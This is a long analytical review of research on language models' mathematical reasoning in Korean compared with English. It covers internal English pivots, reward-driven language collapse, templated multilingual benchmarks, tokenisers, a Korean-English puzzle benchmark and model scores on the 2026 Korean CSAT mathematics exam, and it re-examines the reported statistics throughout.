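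The ETRI researchers interpret their results as internal translation, in which early layers turn Korean into English and middle layers reason in English. Part of their evidence comes from a technique called the logit lens. A model's last step converts its hidden state, a list of numbers, into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens applies that step to an earlier layer's hidden state to show which token the model would produce if it stopped there.

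*Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024) used the logit lens to look for an internal pivot through English in Llama 2 and found signs of one. It cautioned that the hidden states may lie near English words because the model's concepts are biased towards English, without the model translating anything.

*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) tested four newer models on sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, but not Korean. As Llama-3.1-70B continued a French sentence about a boat on a lake, the English words "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared in its middle layers before it wrote their French equivalents. Grammatical words such as *le* and *du* did not pass through English. In Mandarin, the share of words that passed through English ranged from 41% in Aya-23-35B, a model built for many languages, to 71% in Gemma-2-27B.

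Schut and colleagues also steered the models by adding numbers to their hidden states. A suitable set of numbers can steer a model towards a topic, such as animals. Steering generally worked best when the numbers came from English sentences, even if the model was writing in another language. This is stronger evidence than the logit lens alone, because steering changes what the model writes.

In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) applied several methods of reading hidden states to the same states in up to 12 models. The logit lens showed a lot of English, while a method that matches each state to the language whose typical hidden states it most resembles showed less English and more of the task's language. They conclude that the methods measure different things and that none directly reveals a single internal language. They also warn that the logit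 lens may not be meaningful in early layers, where the Korean study relies on it most.

Similarity scores have a simpler problem, which is that they are symmetric. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) found that in one 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, hidden states for well-resourced languages were closer to the English ones, and took this as a sign of an English-centred pathway. The Korean study makes a similar argument from early layers. But closeness between Korean and English states is equally consistent with a shared space that belongs to no language.

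For Korean mathematics, the safest interpretation is that a model's early layers map the text onto representations it also uses for English, and that scores fall when this mapping is weak. The fix would be much the same whether or not we call those representations English.

### When rewards push Korean out

Reinforcement learning can change the language a model writes in. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) reports that as a model's accuracy rises, its written reasoning drifts into the language that dominated its original training, even if every problem is in another language. The paper calls this effect cross-lingual collapse.

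Training that rewards only right answers can shift a model from Korean to English. In an invented example, a model writes eight replies to a Korean problem, six in Korean and two in English. Two of the Korean replies and both English ones are right. With one point for each right answer, the average score is 0.5 for the whole group, 0.33 for the Korean replies and 1 for the English ones. Training favours replies that score above the group's average, so it makes English a little more likely next time, even though the reward doesn't depend on language.

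The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on Korean GSM8K problems, with and without a set of harder problems, and counted the Korean words in the model's replies.

| Training problems | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K, Korean words | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500, Korean words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K only | 43.1% | 94.0% | 27.1% | 86.5% |
| GSM8K and harder problems | 47.5% | 14.5% | 46.7% | 2.1% |

English has a larger advantage on harder problems, which would explain why those problems triggered the collapse. Harder problems also teach more mathematics, so the change of language doesn't account for all of the 19.6 points gained on MATH-500 (500 problems from the MATH collection). When the researchers instead trained the model to imitate Korean solutions to the same harder problems, 94.5% of its words were still Korean and it scored 30.9%. The two runs differ in training method as well as language.

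After training on Korean GSM8K, some models largely stop writing in Korean, while others continue. OLMo-2-7B, whose original training was mostly in English, went from 12.8% to 71.1% accuracy, while the Korean share of its words fell to 0.2%. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 68.3% to 76.2% and still wrote 92.4% of its words in Korean. Switching to another language improves accuracy less when a model already reasons tolerably in Korean.

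One remedy is to also reward the model for using the right language. The researchers tested this most thoroughly in Ukrainian, with Llama-3.2-3B. Ordinary training raised the model's accuracy by 17.1 points, to 70.9%, but left almost no Ukrainian in its working. With a bonus for Ukrainian words, 81.6% of the words were Ukrainian, but accuracy rose only to 62.5%, about half the gain from ordinary training.

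Training is easier if only the final answer has to be in the user's language. *Think in English, Answer in Korean* describes how Cohere and LG CNS trained LuckyStar 111B, a model for Korean businesses, with a penalty of half a point for replying to a Korean prompt in the wrong language. The share of mismatched answers fell from 12.2% to 0.8% in 200 steps. The penalty did not apply to the model's reasoning, which stayed in English.

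### Working that a Korean reader can follow

Cohere and LG CNS had first tried to make the model reason in Korean. They machine-translated 30% of their English reasoning traces, and 30 Korean annotators reviewed samples, but this produced little improvement. The table shows their comparison of Korean and English reasoning alongside two other comparisons. Every problem was in Korean, and every model had extra training. MCLM is a set of translated competition problems.

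| Model | Test | Korean working | English working | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B (UST ablation) | HRM8K | 36.5% | 43.3% | 6.8 |
| LuckyStar 111B | MATH-500 | 85.6% | 93.6% | 8.0 |
| LuckyStar 111B | AIME 2024 | 50.9% | 69.3% | 18.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | MCLM | 25.6% | 48.1% | 22.5 |
| Kanana-1.5-8B | MCLM | 31.8% | 60.5% | 28.7 |

Scores are higher with English working in every comparison, but some of the differences may be overstated. The LuckyStar figures are said to come from early experiments, yet the two for English working are identical to the finished model's scores. If the columns come from different stages of training, they exaggerate how much working in Korean lowers scores.

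The last two rows come from *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025), in which Son, Yang and colleagues trained the KO-REAson models that HAERAE released. They trained these small models on reasoning traces written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, and did not check the answers. If Qwen3-32B reasons less well in Korean, the Korean version had worse training data. None of the three projects trained a model on solutions written by Korean teachers or mathematicians, so nobody knows how much of the loss in performance is due to the Korean language itself and how much to a shortage of good worked solutions in Korean.

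Son and colleagues proposed a compromise in which the model reasons mostly in English but keeps names, quotations and key terms from the problem in Korean. They discarded reasoning traces in which less than 5% or more than 20% of the characters were Korean. Keeping some of the text in Korean is meant to stop the model from mistranslating the problem and then losing the original wording.

On MCLM, mixing Korean and English instead of working only in English raised Gemma's score from 48.1% to 55.8% but lowered Kanana's from 60.5% to 57.4%. The percentages are all consistent with one attempt at each of 129 problems, which would make the differences ten problems and four, and either could be due to chance. On HAE-RAE Bench, a test of Korean language and culture, both models scored higher with mixing than with English, Gemma by 4.6 points and Kanana by 8.4. Korean wording plausibly matters more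 there than in algebra.

Son and colleagues then trained nine models on 260,000 mixed-language examples. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 15.8% to 49.7% on KSM, and the 35-billion-parameter A.X-3.1 from 26.8% to 65.7%. These are large improvements in Korean mathematics, but determining whether the language gap narrowed would require scores on the English versions of the same problems. Son and colleagues report only two declines across all their tests, both under two points, but their results show A.X-3.1 losing 5.1 points on HAE-RAE Bench and 5.7 on CLIcK, which both test Korean language and culture.

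A pupil who doesn't read English can't use a trace with at most 20% Korean characters. UST's last stage is the most practical option so far for that pupil, because it translates the written solution into Korean after the model has solved the problem in English. It failed on only 15 of HRM8K's 8,011 problems, each time because the model reached its length limit. However, UST used 3.6 times as many tokens as solving directly in Korean.

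## Problems generated from templates in several languages

Models may have memorised parts of old public benchmarks such as GSM8K and MGSM. To avoid this, researchers can write templates with blanks for names and numbers and a formula for the answer. A program fills in the blanks and computes the answer, so one template yields as many new problems as needed. If translators prepare the template in several languages and the program uses the same numbers in each, it produces parallel items.

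The problem about Minji's notebooks would make a simple template:

> {name} has {a} notebooks. {She/He} buys {b} more packs with {c} notebooks in each. How many notebooks does {name} have now?

> {name}{은/는} 공책을 {a}권 가지고 있습니다. 한 묶음에 {c}권씩 든 공책을 {b}묶음 더 샀습니다. {name}{이/가} 가진 공책은 모두 몇 권입니까?

The answer is *a* + *b* × *c*. Two fillings look like this:

| | First filling | Second filling |
|---|---|---|
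| Values | Minji, 3, 2, 5 | Jihun, 14, 6, 8 |
| English | Minji has 3 notebooks. She buys 2 more packs with 5 notebooks in each. | Jihun has 14 notebooks. He buys 6 more packs with 8 notebooks in each. |
| Korean | 민지는 공책을 3권 가지고 있습니다. 한 묶음에 5권씩 든 공책을 2묶음 더 샀습니다. | 지훈은 공책을 14권 가지고 있습니다. 한 묶음에 8권씩 든 공책을 6묶음 더 샀습니다. |
| Answer | 13 | 62 |

Templates need separate grammar rules for each language. An English template needs a rule for when to use "she" or "he", and a Korean one needs a rule for the particle after the name, which is 는 after a vowel (민지는) and 은 after a consonant (지훈은). Dobler, Lehnerer and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Reasoning Gym*, avoided some of this work by rewriting the English. The original wording formed plurals by adding an "s" to words such as "tiger", which few languages allow, so they changed it to "tiger: 5".

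A mistake in a template affects every problem generated from it. Enevoldsen and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.8 solve 20 versions of each template and reviewed by hand every template it failed on. Templates also don't rule out memorisation, because a model may have learned the pattern of a well-known problem even if it has never seen it with those particular numbers.

### New names and new numbers

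In January 2026, Xu, Uemura and colleagues (2026), in *MGSM-Pro*, turned 248 of the 250 MGSM problems into templates in nine languages, not including Korean. They tested each model on five fillings per template. Changing only the names made little difference, but changing the numbers lowered scores considerably:

| Model | English, original | English, new numbers | Japanese, original | Japanese, new numbers |
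|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 98.0% | 94.4% | 90.7% | 87.6% |
| GPT-5 | 96.8% | 92.8% | 90.7% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 98.4% | 92.7% | 88.7% | 79.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.8% | 83.1% | 86.7% | 74.9% |

Scores may be lower on the new problems because the arithmetic is harder, rather than because the models memorised the originals. Xu and colleagues turned reasoning modes off or to their lowest setting, which makes arithmetic errors more likely. When they used GPT-5.4 to classify Gemini 2.5 Flash's mistakes on the new English problems, it found arithmetic errors in 14.8% of replies and misreadings in 0.8%.

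The gap between English and Japanese widened for GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3 but narrowed for the two Gemini models. The "original" scores in Japanese and French probably include problems that no model could get right. If so, the drops in these languages are understated. GPT-5 scored 89.9% on the original French problems, almost exactly the 90.0% that Google's auditors measured before they repaired the translations.

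Enevoldsen and colleagues made a similar comparison with more models and more careful templates. Scores were 3.1 points lower on template problems than on the originals. The drop was smallest in English, at 1.7 points, and largest in Russian, at 5.5. This does not support memorisation as the main cause of the language gap, because English scores should have fallen the most if models did better in English mainly by remembering the published English problems. The estimate for English is imprecise, however, with a 95% interval from −0.6 to 4.0.

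### One hundred templates in 15 languages

Enevoldsen and colleagues released the benchmark Multilingual GSM-Symbolic in October 2026. It has 100 templates in each of 15 languages, with 20 fillings per template, for a total of 30,000 problems. The languages include Japanese but not Korean.

Twenty problems generated from one template behave much like a single problem, so the total number of problems overstates the size of the test. A model's score in one language has a standard error of about 2.3 points. Generating more problems from the same templates could reduce that error by at most 3.4%. Halving it would take about 400 templates, and people who can write and check problems are still scarce.

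Enevoldsen and colleagues used the benchmark to ask which features of a model and a language go with higher scores. They tested 35 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, 11 of them both with and without a reasoning mode. They then fitted a mixed logistic model, a regression that predicts the logarithm of the odds of a right answer:

log-odds = β₀ + β₁ · size + β₂ · resource level + β₃ · reasoning + β₄ · distance + … + *u*

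The β terms are the effects of interest, and the dots stand for the remaining features, including combinations such as size with resource level. The last term, *u*, is a sum of adjustments for differences that the features don't explain, such as a template that could be hard in every language or a model family that could be good at mathematics in general. Without these adjustments, six Qwen3 models would count as six independent pieces of evidence, although they share much of their design and training.

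Resource level is the number of a language's pages in Common Crawl, a large public collection of web text. Typological distance is how much a language's grammar differs from that of English on 103 features, such as word order. The table shows the main effects. A standard deviation measures how much a feature varies among the models or languages in the study.

| Feature | Change | Effect on log-odds | Odds of a right answer multiply by |
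|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | One standard deviation (3.6 times as many parameters) | 1.77 | 5.9 |
| Resource level | One standard deviation (7.3 times as many pages) | 0.77 | 2.2 |
| Reasoning mode | From off to on | 0.67 | 2.0 |
| Typological distance | One standard deviation | −0.25 | 0.78 |

The ranking depends on which models and languages the researchers chose. Model size would look less important in a study of models with between 7 and 14 billion parameters, because one standard deviation in size would be a much smaller change.

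The paper gives the effect of model size as 1.77 in the abstract and conclusion, but as 1.88 in its list of findings. The full regression gives 1.768, so 1.77 belongs with the other effects in the table. The higher figure matches the 1.881 in a separate regression that leaves out reasoning mode. The same mix-up may have affected a rule of thumb in the appendix, that doubling a model's size has the same effect as about 15 times as much text in the language. The full regression gives about 11 times.

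The scores of larger models depended less on a language's resource level, and so did those of models in reasoning mode. Scores nearing 100% do not fully explain the effect of size. When Enevoldsen and colleagues kept only the 20 models that scored below 90% in English, size still reduced the resource gap, though the effect was about 30% weaker. Size did not reduce the disadvantage of a language whose grammar is far from English.

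### Is a 32B model in Marathi like a 10B model in English?

According to the abstract, these effects make a 32B model in Marathi, an Indian language, perform like a 10B model in English. This comparison helps developers see how large the language gap is, but the raw scores suggest that it is often much larger.

| Model in Marathi | Score | Smaller model in English | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 80.2% | Qwen2.5-3B | 81.5% |
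| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.0% | Qwen2.5-7B | 92.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 86.7% | Gemma 3 4B | 87.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, reasoning | 90.2% | Qwen3.5-4B, reasoning | 97.5% |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | 69.7% | Olmo 3 7B Think | 95.5% |

In the Qwen2.5 family, the 72-billion-parameter model did about as well in Marathi as the 3-billion-parameter model did in English. The abstract gives a ratio of about three, but none of these families comes close to it.

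The regression averages over all the families, and some are very unusual. Apertus-70B, for instance, scored 22.7% in English and averaged 58.5% in the other languages. Such a result lowers the estimated advantage of English. It also looks like a formatting or prompting problem, since a model seems unlikely to learn to solve word problems in Estonian and Hindi but not in English. The 32B and 10B comparison is therefore best read as a description of the fitted curve, not as a prediction for any particular model.

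### Does Korean suffer from its tokeniser?

A tokeniser that cuts Korean into many small pieces could make the text harder for a model to process. Kannekanti, Chavan and Sandilya (2026), in *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size*, counted the tokens in professional translations of the same 1,997 news sentences. The table gives the average per sentence.

| Tokeniser | English | Korean | Ratio |
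|---|---|---|---|
| Original LLaMA | 30.5 | 98.2 | 3.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 29.3 | 73.7 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5 | 26.6 | 45.7 | 1.7 |

About half of LLaMA's Korean tokens were single bytes. Its vocabulary lacked many Korean syllables, so the tokeniser split each missing one into the three bytes that encode it. Qwen2.5 has a much larger vocabulary and needs only 11% more tokens for Korean than for German.

Tokenisers designed for Korean split Korean text into even fewer tokens. A.X K1 is a 519-billion-parameter model trained for Korean and English. According to *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026), a sample of Korean mathematics averages 813 tokens with the model's tokeniser, 1,174 with OpenAI's and 1,298 with Qwen3's. A.X K1 also has a fairly small gap between the two languages on the 2025 AIME, scoring 89.8% in English and 86.9% in Korean, while DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 88.4% and 78.1%. But A.X K1's later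 training included 441,000 worked mathematics examples in Korean, so the small gap can't be attributed to the tokeniser.

Enevoldsen and colleagues tested whether models with higher fertility than others in the same language scored lower. The effect was −0.04, which was not significantly different from zero (*p* = 0.19). In the regression without reasoning mode, it was −0.07, which just reached significance. Both estimates are far smaller than the effects of model size and resource level.

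This only partly answers the question, because a language's average fertility has a correlation of 0.8 with its distance from English, and the regression can't separate their effects. If every tokeniser handles a language badly, the resulting harm will show up as an effect of distance. Still, the result makes it unlikely that a Korean user could close the gap just by choosing a model whose tokeniser splits Korean into fewer tokens.

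### Errors that appear late in a solution

Kang and colleagues attributed most of the language gap to models misreading the problem. Enevoldsen and colleagues tested this by checking at which stage of a solution models' performance begins to differ between languages. Each template comes with a worked solution, so a program can search a model's reply for the numbers that go into each calculation, the intermediate results and the final answer. In the notebook problem, the starting numbers are 3, 2 and 5, the intermediate result is 10 and the final answer is 13.

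They ran a separate regression for each stage, leaving out reasoning mode:

| Feature | Numbers used | Intermediate results | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource level | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| Typological distance | −0.09 | −0.17 | −0.29 |
| Model size | 0.49 | 0.93 | 1.88 |

The effects of language grow from left to right. Enevoldsen and colleagues conclude that the gap builds up at every stage, not only when the model parses the problem.

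But the effect of model size also grows from left to right, and faster than the effect of resource level. Relative to model size, resource level matters most at the first stage (0.30 against 0.49) and least at the last (0.71 against 1.88). The final answer is right only if everything before it is right, so anything that helps or hurts a model tends to have its largest effect at the last stage. A reply without a readable answer also fails only at that stage, and models fail to follow the required format more often in some languages than in others.

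The first stage is also a weak test of understanding, because a model can copy every number from a problem and still misread how the numbers are related. For example, the model that misread the candle problem had found the right numbers, so it would have passed this stage.

Xu and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to classify the errors, checked a sample of its classifications by hand, and got different results. The table shows how often DeepSeek V3 made each kind of error on problems with new numbers. A reply can contain more than one kind.

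| Error | English | Japanese | Swahili | Twi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread the language | 1.2% | 9.2% | 7.2% | 62.0% |
| Faulty logic | 5.2% | 13.6% | 12.8% | 52.4% |
| Faulty arithmetic | 4.0% | 4.8% | 3.6% | 3.2% |

Arithmetic hardly depended on the language. Misreading and faulty logic both increased, and in Japanese they increased by about the same amount. Xu and colleagues found that misreadings often led to faulty logic later in the reply. This fits the view that much of the gap starts with reading, even if the errors only become visible later. Repeating Kang and colleagues' experiment on these problems would help test this view by showing whether the later errors disappear once the model has the English version.

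### What the regression can predict for Korean

Korean has plenty of web text, but its grammar is very different from that of English. If Korean follows the pattern in the 15 languages, larger models should overcome most of any disadvantage caused by the amount of text, but not the disadvantage caused by distance from English. Ko and colleagues' results on HRM8K roughly fit this pattern, since the odds ratios fell steeply at first and then more gently as the models grew. However, six models from two families are too few to confirm it.

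Predicting a Korean score is harder. Enevoldsen and colleagues left out each language in turn, fitted the regression to the rest and predicted the missing scores. Their predictions were off by 3.2 points for a language's average and by 6.0 for an individual model's score in that language. The Korean gap of Qwen3-4B on PolyMath's easiest problems was 5.8 points, so a prediction would typically be off by as much as the gap. Adding results from ten templates in the missing language cut the error for individual models to 4.2 points, and ten templates would not be much work for a Korean teacher.

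Dobler and colleagues included Korean in their set of generated problems, and two native speakers rated samples of each task. The set has 94 tasks, ranging from algebra to logic and games. Each task has the same 50 problems in 14 languages, and each model attempted every problem eight times.

| Model | English | Korean | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28.4% | 25.9% | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 44.8% | 41.3% | 3.5 |
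| Qwen3-8B | 45.7% | 43.9% | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% | 49.2% | 5.0 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 21.0% | 9.7% | 11.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 49.2% | 36.7% | 12.5 |

The gaps between languages are modest, perhaps because many tasks, such as finding the next number after 8, 14, 20, 26, 32, 38 and 44, require little reading. The gaps don't shrink as the Qwen models get larger. Dobler and colleagues write that English consistently had the highest scores, but Qwen3-1.7B scored higher in seven other languages, including Japanese, than in English.

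Korean was gpt-oss-20b's worst language, 4.5 points below Swahili, whereas every other model did better in Korean than in Swahili on the same problems. Faulty Korean templates would have hurt the other models too. The test translates answer words such as "True", so gpt-oss-20b may have reasoned in English and lost points for giving the right answer in the wrong language. Reading its replies would show whether this happened.

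### When is a gap small enough to ignore?

The closest comparison of English and Korean with generated problems uses puzzles instead of school mathematics. *NOLLI* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026), released in August 2026, contains 7,500 puzzles. Eight types, including Sudoku, Minesweeper and a spreadsheet exercise, appear in both languages as direct translations. The researchers wrote the English and Korean templates themselves and used the same settings for both to generate 2,400 puzzles per language. They tested 15 models but excluded three from the comparison because those models solved less than 3% of the benchmark.

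They wanted to show that the language made no important difference. An ordinary significance test can't do this, since a test with very few puzzles will usually find no difference even if a large one exists. An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof, so that a researcher has to collect enough evidence to rule out a large gap. For one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it works as follows:

1. Fix a margin in advance. Choi and colleagues chose 10 points in either direction.
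2. Measure the gap and its standard error. The model scored 49.5% in English and 44.5% in Korean, a gap of 5.0 points with a standard error of about 1.4.
3. Suppose that the true gap is at least 10 points in favour of English. The measured gap is 5 points below that, or about 3.5 standard errors, which would happen by chance about three times in 10,000.
4. Suppose instead that the true gap is at least 10 points in favour of Korean. The measured gap is then 15 points away, which is even less likely.
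5. If both suppositions are sufficiently unlikely (the usual limit is 5%), conclude that the true gap lies inside the margin.

Testing 12 models makes a lucky result more likely, so Choi and colleagues tightened the limit. All 12 models passed. The gaps ranged from −2.7 points for Solar-100B, which did better in Korean, to 5.0 points for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

The margin of 10 points is too wide for most questions about language gaps. It comes from how the researchers set the puzzles' difficulty. They adjusted each type until Gemini 3 Flash solved about 75% of the easy puzzles, 50% of the medium ones and 25% of the hard ones, within 10 points either way. That tolerance is sensible for setting difficulty, but it is unrelated to how large a gap would matter to a Korean user. With this many puzzles, the gaps of 5.5 and 5.8 points that other researchers have found on Korean mathematics would also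 count as equivalent.

A model can pass the equivalence test and still have a clear language gap. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's measured gap is about 3.5 standard errors from zero, so its disadvantage in Korean is very unlikely to be chance. Ten of the 12 models did better in English, and the average gap was 1.4 points.

With a margin of 5 points, ten models would still pass (before any correction for multiple tests), while DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-27B would fail. This result is more useful than the published one. Testing a margin of 1 point would require roughly 13,500 puzzles per language for a model that solves half of them, even if its two scores were identical. A generator could easily produce that many, but running large models on them would be expensive.

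These puzzles may also understate the disadvantage of working in Korean. Every Sudoku comes with the same instructions, and the rest is digits, while each school word problem tells a new story that a model could misread. The small gaps are good evidence that models can reason about a puzzle equally well, or nearly so, when the instructions are in Korean, but much weaker evidence about how well they read Korean.

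### The letters inside a syllable

Choi and colleagues also adapted two puzzle types to the letters of the Korean alphabet (자모, *jamo*). In the Cipher puzzles, a model decodes a secret message. In the Korean versions, it must split each syllable into letters, change some of them and put the syllable back together. For example, moving the first consonant of 민 one place along the alphabet gives 빈.

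In the other type, Cryptarithmetic, letters stand for digits in a sum, and the model has to work out the digit for each letter. The table shows how the results of six of the models differed between the two types.

| Model | Cipher, English | Cipher, Korean | Cryptarithmetic, English | Cryptarithmetic, Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 95.3% | 93.7% | 96.0% | 97.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.0% | 69.3% | 89.7% | 95.0% |
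| Qwen3.5-397B | 65.0% | 26.7% | 59.7% | 65.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 66.3% | 8.7% | 42.0% | 43.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 74.3% | 5.7% | 52.7% | 56.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 55.7% | 0.7% | 48.3% | 15.3% |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 68.7 points lower on the Korean ciphers than on the English ones, but slightly higher on the Korean number puzzles. Half of the 12 models scored higher on Cryptarithmetic in Korean. Three scored about 33 points lower, so some models did much worse in Korean even though there was "no systematic penalty" across the group.

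The English and Korean ciphers are different puzzles, so the 68.7-point figure is not a language gap in the usual sense. The hardest English ciphers use two layers of encryption, while a published Korean example applies six steps in a row. Choi and colleagues again adjusted the puzzles until their difficulty suited Gemini 3 Flash, and did so separately in each language. If that model is unusually good with Korean letters, the Korean ciphers will be unusually hard for other models.

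The researchers repeated the process with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the reference model. Averaged over the three difficulty levels, DeepSeek scored 52.7% in English and 51.0% in Korean, as the procedure more or less guarantees. Gemini 3 Flash now scored 30.0% in English and 76.0% in Korean. The size and even the direction of the gap depend on which model the researchers used to set the difficulty.

A follow-up experiment is more convincing because it stays within Korean. Choi and colleagues took 150 puzzles about changing the letters in syllables and split the work into parts. The scores are averages over the 12 models:

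| Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Change letters that are already separate | 97.9% |
| Split syllables, then change the letters | 26.7% |
| Change the letters, then join them into syllables | 28.2% |
| Split, change and join | 21.9% |

Models followed the rule almost perfectly when they received the letters one by one, but failed when they had to convert between letters and syllables. Tokenisation is a plausible reason. A computer normally stores 민 as a single character, and a tokeniser passes it on whole, joined to neighbouring characters, or as bytes that don't correspond to ㅁ, ㅣ and ㄴ. The model doesn't receive the separate letters, so it must have learned the spelling of each syllable from elsewhere. The experiment doesn't prove this explanation, because Choi and colleagues had no matching English test that hides letters in the same way.

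The number puzzles complicate the explanation. A sample puzzle asks for the value of 얼굴 ("face"), printed as two whole syllables, so a model has to split words into letters there too, and several models evidently did. The puzzles may be easier because the model doesn't have to recombine the letters, or because a wrong split is likely to make the sum fail and so lead the model to recheck it.

The Korean script is therefore an obstacle for tasks about spelling, but it is unlikely to cause the gap in school mathematics, because counting Minji's notebooks doesn't require identifying the letter ㄱ in 권.

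## Models sitting the Korean university entrance exam

Templates change the numbers in a published problem so that a model can't recall the answer. A new exam also prevents recall, because its problems haven't been published yet. The Korean university entrance exam, the CSAT, is also useful for studying language gaps because its problems are originally written in Korean, so no translator can have changed their meaning.

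*Evaluating Large Language Models on the 2026 Korean CSAT Mathematics Exam* (Pyeon, Heo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the people who write the exam move into a closed facility about 40 days beforehand, with no electronic devices or outside contact. The 2026 exam took place on 13 November 2025, with 554,174 candidates. The institute that runs it put the mathematics paper online at 14:10 that day. Within two hours, Pyeon and colleagues at Chungnam National University had typed up all 46 questions and started giving them to language models.

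The two-hour deadline mainly protects against a developer quietly updating a model. The team used only models released before the exam, so the questions would still not have been in an unchanged model's training data a month later.

Scores on old exams are harder to interpret. In November 2026, *‘국어 지문도 안 봤는데 다 맞혔다’…수능 문제 쉽게 푸는 AI* (장, 2026) reported that an AI model had correctly answered four questions from the 2026 Korean-language paper, then a year old, without seeing the reading passage. Someone guessing among five options would have a 1 in 625 chance of getting all four right. The model may have seen the paper in training, or it may have worked out the answers from the wording of the options.

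Even a new exam resembles earlier ones, because the question at each number has had the same type and point value since 2022. Past exams are public, and HRM8K contains questions from some of them. A model may therefore have trained on many similar questions, just as human candidates practise on them.

### The 2026 paper

Candidates have 100 minutes for 30 questions. They all answer the same 22, then eight more from one elective (probability and statistics, calculus or geometry). Pyeon and colleagues gave the models all three electives, making 46 questions in total.

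One calculus question describes a solid whose base lies between the curve *y* = √(*x* + *x* ln *x*) and the *x*-axis, from *x* = 1 to *x* = 2. Every cross-section perpendicular to the *x*-axis is an equilateral triangle. A triangle with side *y* has an area of (√3/4)*y*², so

volume = (√3/4) ∫₁² (*x* + *x* ln *x*) d*x* = √3(3 + 8 ln 2)/16

The Korean word for "equilateral triangle", 정삼각형, differs by one syllable from the word for "square", 정사각형. A model that confused the two would get 3/4 + 2 ln 2, but all five answer options contain √3, which could reveal the mistake. Apart from a few exact terms, the question requires much less Korean than a word problem about notebooks.

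The 24 models all came from a list of strong performers on the 2025 AIME. The table shows how some of them did on typed questions when both the questions and the instructions were in Korean.

| Model | Correct answers out of 46 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Codex | 46 | 100% |
| Grok 4 | 45 | 97.8% |
| GPT-5 | 44 | 95.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 44 | 95.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42 | 91.3% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 41 | 89.1% |
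| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37 | 80.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 | 71.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10 | 21.7% |

The study describes its scores as exam points scaled to 100, but they are clearly the percentage of questions answered correctly. Under the points system, a model that missed one question would have scored 97.4, 98.0 or 98.7, not 97.8, depending on whether the question was worth four, three or two points.

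The abstract is more favourable, listing Grok 4, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Pro as all scoring above 97, but this is true only of each model's best result across several conditions. Qwen reached 97.8% when it received the questions as images, and Gemini reached the same score with images and English instructions. Using the best result lets chance raise the scores. It also favours models that accept images, because they took the exam six times while the text-only models took it twice.

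Llama 4 Maverick's score with text questions is suspiciously low. It got only ten questions right in total, while random guessing would get six or seven of the 33 multiple-choice questions right. It got 20 right when it received the same questions as images, and 30 when the instructions were also in English. A model is unlikely to do so much better with images of questions than with their text, so something probably went wrong in the text runs, perhaps in the formatting of the answers.

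The small model gpt-oss-20b got all but two CSAT questions right, in a run that cost about one US cent. Korean was its worst language on the generated problems of Dobler and colleagues, but its CSAT score rules out a general inability to do mathematics in Korean. Some of those generated problems required an answer in words, which the CSAT never does.

Pyeon and colleagues set no time limit and let each model write up to its own maximum length, so long Korean solutions had much more room than on HRM8K. The slowest model, Kimi K2 Thinking, took 565 minutes to complete the exam. It scored 82.6%, but only 12.5% when the researchers excluded answers given after 152 minutes, their equivalent of the time human candidates get.

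Reasoning effort also made a large difference. When the researchers raised it from the lowest level to the highest, GPT-5's score on the same Korean text rose from 82.6% to 100%, a gain of eight questions out of 46.

### English instructions, Korean questions

Pyeon and colleagues also ran each model with what they call English prompts. Only the instructions were in English and the questions stayed in Korean, so this comparison does not test the language gap.

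The instructions also set different tasks. In the Korean version, the model was told to understand the question in Korean and set out its key conditions before solving it. In the English version, it was told to translate the question into English first. The comparison is therefore close to comparing work in Korean (K2K) with Ko and colleagues' translate-first method, except that the model still had the original Korean. A difference in scores could come from the language of the instructions, the translation, or the language the model then worked in.

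With typed text, 12 models did better with the English instructions, nine did better with the Korean ones, and three scored the same. The average score was 85.6% with English instructions and 84.3% with Korean. Half of the 1.3-point difference comes from one model, MiniMax M2, which got 45 questions right with English instructions and 38 with Korean.

The next table groups the results by model family. It includes the runs with images, so each model appears three times.

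| Family | Comparisons | English instructions better | Korean instructions better | Equal | Average advantage of English, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Claude | 9 | 1 | 8 | 0 | −4.3 |
| Grok | 6 | 1 | 4 | 1 | −2.2 |
| Gemini | 6 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 2.5 |

Results are fairly consistent within the Claude and Gemini families, but they go in opposite directions. The instructions may really affect the two families differently, although the comparisons all use the same 46 questions and so provide less evidence than the same number of independent comparisons would. Translating first may have been an unhelpful step for a model that could already read the question, so the results don't show that Claude is better in Korean than in English.

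Other differences look more like chance. Magistral Medium got five more questions right with Korean instructions, while the reasoning version of the same model got two more right with English ones. Even MiniMax's seven extra correct answers are weak evidence. If the language of the instructions made no difference, seven changed results would all favor the same language about once in 64 tries, and the researchers compared 24 models.

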